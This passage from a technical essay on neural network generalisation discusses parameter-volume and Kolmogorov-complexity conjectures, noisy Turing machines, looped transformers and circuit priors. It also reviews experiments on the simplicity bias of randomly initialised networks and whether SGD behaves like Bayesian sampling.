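| Choice of ε | Free | Shrinks like 1/N as data accumulate |

C therefore depends even on weights that don't affect the model's output on any training image, unless we can rule out the inputs where they do. Bushnaq gives the example of a classifier that will never see images above a certain brightness. Excluding those images from the definition can reduce C and so tighten the bound.

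C should be larger than −log₂ V(ε), though he guesses that it tends to be smaller. When w* gives the true probabilities, any parameter setting that stays within ε of it on every input also does so on average. The region that defines C therefore lies inside the one that defines V(ε), and a smaller region takes more bits to specify.

C and −log₂ V(ε) can also grow at different rates as ε shrinks. Take a model that ignores its input and gives the label 1 a probability of 1/2 + θ, where the true probability is 1/2. The log probability changes in proportion to θ, so the share of settings within tolerance is proportional to ε. The average excess loss is proportional to θ², so V(ε) is proportional to √ε. Halving ε therefore adds one bit to C but only half a bit to −log₂ V(ε). Bushnaq leaves open whether C follows such a power law in real networks, and whether the sampling methods that estimate λ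 could also estimate C.

### Two conjectures about imitation

On a universal machine, changing the programming language adds only a fixed number of bits to the length of the shortest program. Bushnaq asks whether the same holds when a neural network replaces the machine. This would require the network and the machine to be able to simulate each other with only a fixed number of extra bits.

In his first conjecture, the machine imitates the network. For any setting w*, a learner that averages over time- and memory-bounded programs should have a total loss of at most

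C(w*, ε, f) + the length of a description of the architecture + the total loss of w*,

plus small terms for ε and for rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true if the machine has enough time and memory. The reason is fairly simple. A random program may happen to begin with a description of the architecture, after which the machine can read the remaining random bits as weights. If the architecture takes 10,000 bits to describe and C is 500, then at least about 2^−10,500 of all programs imitate w* closely. Unlike the program in the coding-theorem argument, this one doesn't need to go through every parameter setting, so it takes little longer than running the network.

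The second conjecture reverses the roles. For any bounded program μ*, a Bayesian learner with the network should have a total loss of at most

C(μ*) + the cost of building the machine inside the network + the total loss of μ*,

plus Nε. If this were true, every function with a short and fast program would have a large share of parameter space. It would supply the lower bound that the coding-theorem argument lacks.

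Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A family of polynomials can't run programs, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles a prior over programs. An ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so it can't simulate every bounded program efficiently. Recurrent networks can simulate a bounded universal machine, and so can transformers with chain of thought, which write out intermediate steps and read them back in. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough, but the proof for such transformers turned out to be harder than he expected.

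The difficulty comes from unused parameters. A machine can stop reading its program, and the unread bits then have no effect, whatever their values. In a network, a spare neuron keeps adding its output to later sums unless other weights prevent it, and restricting those weights to the right range takes bits.

Consider a ReLU neuron that receives seven bits, with its seven weights and its bias drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It outputs zero on every input only if its bias is negative enough to outweigh all of its positive weights together. This happens with a probability of about 3.8 per cent, so silencing the neuron costs 4.7 bits. Silencing a hundred such neurons in this way costs about 470 bits, whereas a machine can ignore a hundred extra bits for nothing. (Later layers could ignore these neurons instead, but that would constrain the weights of the later layers.)

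Bushnaq reports that his constructions keep giving a factor greater than 1 in front of C(μ*). If the factor were 3, the guaranteed share of a function with a 1,000-bit program would be a constant times 2^−3,000 instead of 2^−1,000. Short programs would still have better guarantees than long ones, but the overhead would grow with the program's length instead of staying fixed. He doesn't know whether a better construction would remove the factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

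### Noisy Turing machines

Unused entries in a Turing machine's table can take any value without changing what the machine computes. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) uses this to relate λ directly to program length. It uses the same kind of noisy codes as Murfet and Troiani's later work, with probability distributions as table entries.

Let the parameter space describe machines with N symbols and M states. The table has one row for each combination of symbol and state, so it has MN rows. Each row needs N − 1 numbers for the distribution over symbols to write, M − 1 for the distribution over next states, and two for the three possible moves, which makes M + N in total. Now suppose that a machine with only N′ symbols and M′ states solves the task. It never reads more than M′N′ of the rows, so all the others can vary freely. Each number that stays fixed adds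 at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient. Therefore

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c,

where c is the smallest M′N′ of any machine that solves the task.

Clift and colleagues call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the task relative to their universal machine, though c counts rows rather than bits. For the task of printing one fixed string, they argue that c matches the usual definition up to a constant factor if the machine is allowed to run for long enough.

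The test case is a machine with three symbols and two states that has to detect whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. The parameter space has 6 × 5 = 30 dimensions, so λ would be 15 in a regular model. At one solution, 14 of the dimensions can vary without changing the output, which gives λ ≤ 8. Estimates from sampling ranged from 8.1, for strings of up to seven letters, to 3.2, for strings of up to ten. These estimates are compatible with the bound but rough, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 3.5. The aim was to show that λ can be estimated with little computation.

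The theorem establishes that tasks with short programs have low learning coefficients. The parameter explanation depends on the converse, that a low learning coefficient implies a short program. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* proposed a relation in that direction, that K(f) is "sort of" at most a constant multiple of λ.

For noisy Turing machines, error correction is an obstacle to any such relation. A majority vote over three runs halves a protected entry's contribution to λ, and a vote over five runs cuts it to a third. If the voting adds little to λ, more runs can make λ an arbitrarily small fraction of the program's length. Clift and colleagues note that λ depends on how a program uses its symbols and states, while c depends only on how many there are.

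### Small weights in looped transformers

A stronger form of agreement exists for the size of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with a working memory that grows at each step, until the network signals that it has finished. Such a network can run any program. Its weights must be multiples of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. Among all networks of this kind that compute f, of whatever width, take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Musat proves that

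smallest sum of squares / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

One direction of the proof turns the network into a program by listing its nonzero weights. The other stores the shortest program for f in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, next to a fixed circuit that reads and runs it. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight in a large matrix can hold nearly log₂ K(f) bits, while its value holds only a few.

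This result holds in both directions, so in these networks the function with the smallest weights is also close to the one with the shortest program. However, even a program of a million bits is far from the limit. The formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights for it, while the matrix in Musat's construction needs about 375,000. The theorem also describes only the best possible network for each function and doesn't show that training finds it.

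It doesn't settle Bushnaq's second conjecture either, because the size of the smallest parameter setting that computes a function may be only weakly related to how much of parameter space computes it. Musat studied growing networks whose weights are all drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights goes to infinity, the probability of drawing a network with small weights goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. Musat treats this as a partial negative result, since the networks with infinitely many nonzero weights might still have a useful prior over programs.

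### Boolean circuits as the standard

Feed-forward networks can't run loops, so program length may be the wrong standard for them. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, Hänni proposes Boolean circuits instead. In this setup, a circuit drawn from a prior that favours short descriptions labels both the training and the test inputs. The ideal learner conditions this prior on the training labels. To explain why a network generalises, one would show that its predictions are close to the ideal learner's.

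A link between weights and circuits already has some support. According to Musat, Jacot proved in 2025 that the smallest weight norm a residual network needs to approximate a function can be bounded above and below in terms of the size of the smallest circuit that approximates it. But Hänni's proposal concerns the whole prior, and he identifies two steps that nobody has proved.

One possible way to make the two complexities agree is to replace the simplicity prior with a uniform prior over all circuits up to some size. A uniform prior over programs of a fixed length already favors those that read fewer bits, because the unread bits can take any value. Gates that don't affect the output could have the same effect in circuits, but Hänni suspects that the result depends on which circuits are permitted and on the size limit. He thinks the correspondence might hold up to some limit and then fail.

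Random layered circuits make this worry more concrete. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) analyses a machine in which each node computes a Boolean function of the nodes below it. Fink proves that adding layers drives the distribution of outputs towards algorithmic probability, the distribution in Levin's coding theorem. With still more layers, the outputs collapse onto the two constant functions, true and false. A follow-up, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), derives the distribution for finite width and depth, and suggests that the structure at intermediate depths may explain why networks with too many parameters can generalise.

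A version with seven input bits and seven nodes per layer shows why the collapse happens. Each node's function of the layer below is chosen uniformly at random. There are 128 possible inputs and 128 possible states of each layer. If two inputs produce the same state in one layer, they also produce the same state in every later layer. The first layer reduces the 128 inputs to about 81 distinct states on average, and after roughly 250 layers all of them have usually merged into one, so the output is the same for every input.

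In this version, the bias toward simplicity also favours only lopsided tables and gives no advantage to other functions with short programs. The first layer treats all 128 inputs alike, so two tables with the same number of 1s are equally probable at any depth. For example, the rule "1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1" has 64 ones in its table, and it is exactly as probable as any random-looking table with 64 ones. The London Institute's talk page for *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) describes Fink's theorem in weaker terms, as an "exponential decay in complexity". Many different measures of complexity fit that description, and exponential decay alone doesn't guarantee that each function with a short program gets its full share of the probability.

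Hänni also does not prove the step from an actual network, with its usual distribution of random weights, to a uniform prior over circuits. He stresses this step because he is fairly sure that many Bayesian learners with parameters generalise badly, in which case an explanation of good generalisation that applied to all of them would be wrong.

Hänni's example is an infinitely wide network in the limit where it becomes a *Gaussian process*, so its outputs on any set of inputs jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. For Boolean inputs, he believes such a network in effect fits a weighted sum of XORs of the input bits, with weights that depend on how many bits each XOR combines. That would be closer to polynomial fitting than to a search for small circuits. He speculates that the network fails to learn intermediate variables, which a circuit computes once and then reuses. He warns that his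 calculation for this example was loose and may be wrong.

### Is Kolmogorov complexity equally relative?

In a comment, Hoogland defended the learning coefficient by pointing out that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a reference machine. He is right that neither quantity is absolute, but the invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can differ between universal machines. Bushnaq's second conjecture is meant to give a similar guarantee for networks, but it remains unproved even for architectures that can run programs.

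Hoogland's "wild conjecture" involves an increasing function that converts one model class's learning coefficients (λ) into another's. After Skalse dismissed the conjecture as trivially true, Hoogland suggested requiring the function to range over all real numbers. This doesn't help, because such a function can still be bounded on the limited range of λ in a given class.

We can give the conjecture content by requiring one constant c to work for models of growing size. In that form, it does not hold for all models. One counterexample compares two models. The first consists of k separate copies of f(x) = θ³x, each with its own parameter and output. Its learning coefficient is k/6 if all the true slopes are 0 and k/2 if they are all 1/2. The second consists of k copies of f(x) = (1/2 + θ³)x, for which the two values swap. An increasing function would have to send k/6 to within c of k/2, and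 k/2 to within c of k/6, which is impossible once k is greater than 6c.

Both of these models have short descriptions, so excluding complicated wiring wouldn't make the conjecture true. It could still be true for a narrower class, such as the architectures people use, but then the argument has to rely on some property of those architectures.

The choice of machine remains a problem for Kolmogorov complexity on small datasets. Musat describes a proposal by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) to measure program length relative to the information already available, which a program can use without adding to its length. By that standard, the coin-toss table r is complex for anyone who doesn't already have a copy of it.

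## Which functions randomly initialised networks favour

Nobody has proved that functions with simple parameters in an ordinary network are also simple by a measure independent of the network. But researchers can test the claim by drawing a network's weights at random many times and checking whether the most frequent functions are simple by such a measure.

### Counting tables

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled between ten million and ten billion parameter settings for the seven-bit network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. They tried Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths, and the choice of distribution made very little difference.

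They ranked the resulting tables from most to least frequent. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with no adjustable constants:

P(table of rank r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128).

This formula gives the most common table a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. A flat prior would give every table a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

Most of this range is extrapolated. A table needs a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ to appear once, on average, in ten billion draws. If Zipf's law holds throughout, only about 110 million tables are that common, and together they have about a fifth of the total probability. The other four fifths belong to tables too rare for the experiment to measure their frequencies.

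The common tables all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A table's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean expression and with two measures of sensitivity, meaning how readily the output changes when the input changes. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on targets of different complexity, its error on new inputs rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

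They also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, recording the labels that random weights gave to the images. There are too many possible labellings to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so they approximated the network with a Gaussian process instead. They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the fraction of images that have a differently labelled point very close by. More probable labellings had lower ratios.

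### A bias that one can prove

The coding-theorem argument shows what form a bias must take if one exists, but does not show that one exists. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a bias exists for a very small network, a perceptron with n input bits and no constant term. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its input bits is above zero and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If changing the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n.

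The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Let A be the set of negative weights. Flipping every input bit that has a negative weight only reorders the 2^n inputs, so t stays the same. After the flip, the perceptron outputs 1 exactly when the weights on the active inputs have a greater total size than the weights in A. So t is the number of subsets of the weights whose total size is greater than A's. Barring ties, all 2^n subsets have different totals, so each choice of signs gives a different t. All choices of signs are equally probable, so all values of t are too.

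For seven bits, the all-zero table is the only one with t = 0, so its probability is 1/128, compared with 2^−128 under a flat prior. About 96 per cent of tables drawn from the flat prior have between 53 and 75 ones, compared with only 18 per cent of those produced by random perceptrons.

This is a bias toward low *entropy*, which here depends only on the fraction of ones in the table. Entropy is lowest when all the outputs are the same and highest when half of them are ones. Mingard and colleagues prove that a table with t ones has a formula with fewer than 2nt connectives, so a table with very few ones always has a short formula.

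But many tables with short formulas have high entropy. The rule "copy the last bit" gives the table 0101…, which has 64 ones, as do a vast number of patternless tables. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these tables, so it doesn't explain why 0101… was much more common in 100 million draws than the average table with 64 ones that a perceptron can compute. The preference among tables with the same t was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones.

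Mingard and colleagues proved that in networks with infinitely wide layers, the bias toward low entropy grows stronger with each added ReLU layer, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The proof covers only entropy, so it doesn't show that functions with short programs and balanced outputs have a high probability at initialisation.

### Weakening the bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025, preprint 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that these experiments all lacked a way to change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for good generalisation. They solve this problem by using the tanh activation function instead of ReLU.

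The network has seven input bits and ten hidden layers of 40 neurons, enough to express every truth table. Each weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width. When σ_w is small, each layer makes different inputs more alike, which physicists call the *ordered* regime. When σ_w is above 1 (with no constant terms), each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. In this *chaotic* regime, two inputs that differ in a single bit can have almost unrelated outputs after many layers.

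A ReLU network does not behave like this, because scaling up all the weights in a layer does not change the sign of the final output, and so does not change the table. Constant terms complicate this slightly, but Mingard and colleagues found that σ_w barely affected the prior of the ReLU network. Sterkenburg, discussing the 2018 experiment, reports that the prior is insensitive to how one samples the parameters, which is true of ReLU networks but not of tanh networks.

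Mingard, Rees and colleagues show in their supplementary material that the bias can disappear entirely. As the number of tanh layers, their width and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent. Each output in the table is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the others, so the prior gives every function the same probability.

The finite-network experiment used 100 million randomly drawn parameter settings at values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior was very close to both the ReLU prior and Zipf's law. As σ_w rose, the bias toward simple tables weakened.

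Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest tables are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average table. This is a very strong bias by most standards, but there are far more complex tables than simple ones. In the earlier example with 2^k tables at level k, the simplest table would have to be 2^121 times as probable as the average table for all levels to have the same total probability, and 10²⁵ is only about 2^83.

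The samples matched this calculation. At σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of Lempel-Ziv complexity. At σ_w = 8, it rose steeply with complexity, so almost all random draws were complex.

The two settings have the same expressivity, and therefore the same VC dimension of 128, because a Gaussian distribution of any width can produce any weights. Both networks can even have the same prior over parameters if all weights are drawn at the σ_w = 1 scale and one network multiplies them by eight before using them. The networks then differ only in their parameter-function map. The statement "learning favours parameter settings with a large volume around them" applies equally to both, but the functions that occupy those volumes are mostly simple in one network and mostly complex in the other.

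### What the weaker bias does to learning

To see whether this affects generalisation, Mingard and colleagues trained both networks until they fitted 64 of the 128 rows, then tested them on the rest. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

The network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than the one with σ_w = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. As expected, the σ_w = 1 network's most common solution was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically found more complex solutions.

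However, σ_w also sets the starting point for training, so it could affect generalisation in other ways. ReLU networks provide a control, because their prior hardly changes with σ_w. When Mingard and colleagues trained ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, σ_w had little effect on generalisation. This supports the view that the prior caused the difference between the tanh networks. But with squared-error loss, ReLU networks that started with large weights generalised worse even though their prior was the same, so the initial weights don't matter only through the prior. Mingard and colleagues attribute the worse generalisation to solutions that separate the two labels by only a small margin.

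Mingard and colleagues mainly weakened the bias and did not find a way to make it significantly stronger. Below σ_w = 1, tanh is almost linear, so the network behaves more like a perceptron and the bias becomes slightly weaker again, with no appreciable effect on generalisation. Their results show that a weaker bias does harm on simple targets, but not whether a stronger one would help.

### Predicting the complexity of what training finds

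If the prior matters as much as these results suggest, it should help predict what training finds. As in the Occam bound, a function with error rate ε fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on a quarter of the rows fits 64 examples with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. To predict the complexity K of the trained function, Mingard and colleagues used

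P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m,

where P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K. The average is over the five functions of complexity K that make the fewest errors. P(K) depends only on the network, and the other factor depends only on the target and the number of examples.

They compared the predictions with trained networks for three targets and several training set sizes. They measured disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence between prediction and training was 0.27 for one network and 0.28 for the other, compared with 2.26 between the two trained networks. The formula therefore accounts for most of the effect of σ_w. Using one or fifty functions at each level, instead of five, made little difference.

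The match isn't exact, since the predicted and measured average complexities differed by a statistically significant amount in all but two cases. The formula also predicts only how complex the learned function will be, and two functions of the same complexity can agree with the target on very different numbers of unseen rows. Whether gradient descent finds individual functions in proportion to the prior is a separate question.

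The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Larger σ_w and more layers increased the error on new images. Random networks with larger σ_w had higher critical sample ratios. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with random ones, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had with complex Boolean targets. But these networks are too large for the calculation that predicted the trained functions in the seven-bit case, so the image results show only that the same trends occur.

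### Architectures that prefer complex functions

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues varied the architecture more widely in *Neural Redshift* (2024). Most of their random networks take two numbers between −1 and 1 and return one number, so one can draw each network's function as a greyscale picture, with the inputs as coordinates and the output as brightness.

They measured its complexity in three ways:

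- *Frequency.* They split the picture into waves and averaged the frequencies, giving more weight to stronger waves. A picture with equal amounts of frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5.
- *Polynomial order.* They did the same with a standard series of polynomials in place of waves.
- *Compressibility.* They ran Lempel-Ziv compression on the list of outputs and took the size of the dictionary it built.

Nearly all ReLU networks computed smooth, low-frequency functions, at every depth from one to six layers and with weights up to ten times the usual size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity, which need not be low.

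Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size on complexity for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth because signals can bypass the nonlinear steps. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, even in ReLU networks. Width had no effect on complexity, although wider networks can express more functions.

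Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It has one layer of sine neurons, each with a fixed frequency, and its parameters set the strength and phase of each wave. With random parameters, the output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but Teney and colleagues found it practically useless because it has no complexity bias.

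This network has a short description and uses waves, which are among the most common ways to represent functions. Unlike the earlier scrambled network, it has no table or cipher hidden in its wiring. So an ordinary way of parameterising functions can lack simplicity bias entirely.

This also suggests why simplicity bias is so common in the networks people use. Researchers have kept the architectures that learned well and dropped many others. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation may have succeeded partly because of the bias they create, as well as the numerical advantages that people usually cite.

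This study and the tanh experiment agree despite using different inputs, measures and ranges of depth, which strengthens both results. The 2019 proof doesn't conflict with them, because it shows that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias toward low entropy, while the large increases in complexity with depth occurred in networks with other activation functions.

### Transformers and recent work

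The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, shows a similar bias. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce low-complexity sequences, and that architectural choices can change how low the complexity is. They also cite Goldblum and colleagues' earlier finding that language models are biased toward low-complexity sequences even before training. Mingard and colleagues cite related work by Bhattamishra and colleagues on transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence step by step. That work measured complexity by sensitivity to changes in the input.

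*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises this literature as showing that common architectures, with their usual initialisation and training, strongly favour simple functions. It adds that random guessing can therefore find weights that fit the training data when the target is simple. In the seven-bit network, the most common table has a probability of about 1.1 per cent under Zipf's law. If that table is the target, about 90 random draws are enough, on average, to fit any training set taken from it. In the tanh network with σ_w = 8, the simplest tables have an estimated probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so finding one of them exactly would take around 30 trillion draws.

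One can also choose a prior that favours short programs. According to Musat, recent work on transformers does this by giving each set of weights a probability based on the algorithmic complexity of the function it computes. The bias is built into such a prior, so it isn't evidence about the bias of ordinary random weights.

### Functions on which the measures disagree

All these experiments use computable measures in place of Kolmogorov complexity. The measures agree on extreme cases, such as a table of zeros and a record of coin tosses, but can disagree on functions in between.

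The following values are for functions of seven bits. Lempel-Ziv complexity uses the scale of Mingard and colleagues, which counts each phrase as log₂ 128 = 7 and averages the results of reading the truth table forwards and backwards. Average sensitivity is the number of input bits, out of seven, that change the output when flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. A formula in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF, is a list of alternatives joined by OR, each a set of conditions joined by AND. The last column gives the number of conditions in the shortest such formula for each function.

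| Function | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Average sensitivity | Conditions in shortest DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if the last two bits are equal | 1 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Parity (1 if an odd number of bits are 1) | 1 | 91 | 7 | 448 |
| Typical coin-toss table | About 1 | Up to 179 | About 3.5 | Fewer than 448 |

Parity has a very short program, but its sensitivity and DNF length are as high as possible. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is about halfway up the scale. Entropy doesn't distinguish between parity, a function that copies one bit, and a table generated by coin tosses. The Lempel-Ziv values for coin-toss tables can exceed 128, the number of bits in the table itself. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their measure stretches the upper end of the scale.

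Two functions of five bits show why these disagreements matter. The first, whose truth table is 0011 repeated eight times, copies the fourth bit. The second, whose table is 1001 repeated eight times, outputs 1 if the last two bits are equal. Both have a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 20 on the scale for five bits, yet Mingard and colleagues never saw the second in 100 million random draws. When they trained the σ_w = 1 network on 16 of the 32 rows, it could learn the first function but generalised less well on the second.

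The absence of the second table doesn't prove that it is rarer than under a flat prior. A flat prior over 2^32 tables gives each a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so 100 million draws would probably miss any particular one. With four input bits, there are only 65,536 tables, and a flat prior would produce each about 1,500 times in that many draws. Mingard and colleagues found tables in the four-bit case that were much rarer than that.

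With 16 training examples, the five-bit network did worse than chance on parity. Flipping any input bit reverses the parity, so a learner that tends to give similar inputs the same output will often be wrong. With seven input bits and 100 training examples, the network generalised well on both parity and the repeated 1001 table. Enough data can therefore overcome an unfavourable prior on a small problem.

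Several of the studies report that their complexity measures correlate well with one another, but the correlation depends on which functions are compared. Random ReLU networks mostly produce smooth functions, which tend to have low frequency, low polynomial order and a small compressed size. A rapidly oscillating sine wave has a high frequency but a short program. These networks almost never produce one, so a good correlation among the functions they do produce is little evidence of how the measures compare on functions like this. Mingard and colleagues don't know of any comparison between complexity measures on the standard image datasets, so the results based on the critical sample ratio are harder to interpret.

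The sampling experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that common functions are simple than to the claim that simple functions are common. The first claim holds for several architectures and several measures. The repeated 1001 table, however, shows that a function can be simple by most of the measures and still occupy a tiny share of parameter space. The coding-theorem argument is also one-sided, supporting the first claim but not the second.

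### Small weights and short formulas

Musat cites a 2025 proof about two-layer networks with *ternary* weights, meaning that each weight is −1, 0 or 1. It shows that a measure of parameter complexity in these networks is equivalent to disjunctive normal form (DNF) complexity, a known measure of function complexity.

As a simple example, suppose that each hidden neuron switches on only if the input meets all of that neuron's conditions. A weight of 1 means that the corresponding input bit must be 1, a weight of −1 means that it must be 0, and a weight of 0 means that it doesn't matter. The output neuron returns 1 if at least one of the hidden neurons it is connected to is on. The network therefore computes a DNF formula, in which each of these hidden neurons is one alternative and the output neuron joins the alternatives with OR.

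Every nonzero weight has a square of 1, so the sum of the squared weights is the number of nonzero weights, which equals the number of conditions in the formula plus the number of alternatives. If we define a formula's length as this total, finding the smallest weights that compute a function is the same as finding its shortest DNF formula. Copying one bit takes a formula of length 2. Checking whether two bits are equal takes a formula of length 6, because it needs two alternatives with two conditions each.

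This supplies the missing premise for this network. Simple parameters compute functions that are simple as measured by DNF length, which is defined without reference to weights. But DNF length can be very different from program length. Parity on seven bits needs 64 alternatives with seven conditions each, which gives it a DNF length of 512, the highest of any function on seven bits. On 20 bits its DNF length is about 11 million, although the program is hardly any longer than the one for seven bits.

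In the looped transformers that Musat studied, the smallest sum of squared weights that can compute a function instead grows with program length, so the sum for parity stays small however many bits there are. A preference for small weights therefore favours short programs in these transformers, but short formulas in the other architecture.

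## From random parameters to trained networks and real tasks

If random parameters favour simple functions, this explains why trained networks generalise only if two more things are true. Among the functions that fit the data, training has to choose in roughly the same proportions as random sampling would. The tasks people care about also have to be simple by the same standard.

### Comparing training with random sampling

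Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the claim about training by repeating the same training run up to a million times. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run started from new random weights, used the same 10,000 images, and stopped after the first pass that left no training errors. Mingard and colleagues identified each run's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images. A network that fits the training set perfectly could still label those images in any of 2^100, or about 10^30, ways. If training chose evenly among these, two runs would almost never produce the same labels.

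They compared the frequencies with P(f | S), the share that each function has among random networks that fit the data. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, which matches a random network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide.

The two samples agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the total probability in each, and the frequency of each of these functions typically differed between the samples by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian probability and 97.70 per cent of the probability under SGD. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two probabilities for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews and for several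 variants of SGD. Goldblum and colleagues cite related evidence that networks can generalise well when trained on the whole dataset at once, without SGD's noise, and even when trained without gradients.

A rough match is not surprising, because training can usually reach a function from more starting points if the function fills a larger region of parameter space. Earlier work also treated SGD's randomness as a kind of sampling. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate ends up moving around an optimum, and with the right settings the points it visits approximately follow the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which SGD would sample from the posterior at some temperature, namely that the gradient noise is equally strong in every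 direction and does not change over time. In real networks, though, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. The runs above also stopped too early to rely on any steady state.

### How far the agreement goes

Average test errors give a first idea of the differences that remain.

| Task and training method | Trained networks | Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
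| Digits, Adagrad, continued for 64 passes after a perfect fit | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Measurements of the ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Digits with 20% of training labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% |

The Bayesian learner did slightly worse than the trained network in two of the four cases, and the ionosphere test used only 50 examples. Mingard and colleagues report that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020, when they sampled finite Bayesian networks by Monte Carlo methods instead of using a Gaussian process. Hänni says he has no good reason to believe or deny that Bayesian networks generalise as well as trained ones.

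The match between the two methods failed most clearly with randomised labels. Functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the probability under training. So training found nearly all the functions that the Bayesian learner favoured, along with many that it didn't. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the posterior being less biased when labels are noisy. When functions' shares of parameter space differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, those differences outweigh everything else that affects training, but when the shares are more alike, the other influences have a noticeable effect.

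The optimiser's settings matter even with clean labels. When Adam was used on the digits, raising the number of images per step from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 images per step lowered the error to 2.14 per cent. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because they are small compared with the gap between any of these networks and guessing.

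The match over hundreds of functions is also less independent evidence than it seems. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. One can therefore estimate a function's probability by multiplying the chances of getting each of the hundred images right or wrong, as that function does. If the same images are hard for two learners, the functions will also have similar probabilities under both.

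The choice of task may also have contributed to the agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process. Hänni suspects that the Gaussian process behaves more like polynomial fitting than like a search for small circuits. If he is right, the two may agree on handwritten digits only because digits are easy enough for a learner of that kind. Zhang and colleagues' kernel method, which has no hidden layers to train, also did well on digits.

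What a network learns also depends on when training stops. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes an experiment by Power and colleagues in which a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, when the training loss was close to its minimum, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs at the first perfect fit. Doing so here would yield a lookup table, while training for longer would yield a general method that fits the same data.

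### Parity: a short program that gradients miss

A sharper test uses a function that a Bayesian learner would find but gradient descent would miss. One such function labels a 100-bit input 1 if an odd number of ten fixed, secretly chosen bits are 1. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100, so specifying the ten takes 44 bits, and the rest of the program is a line or two of code.

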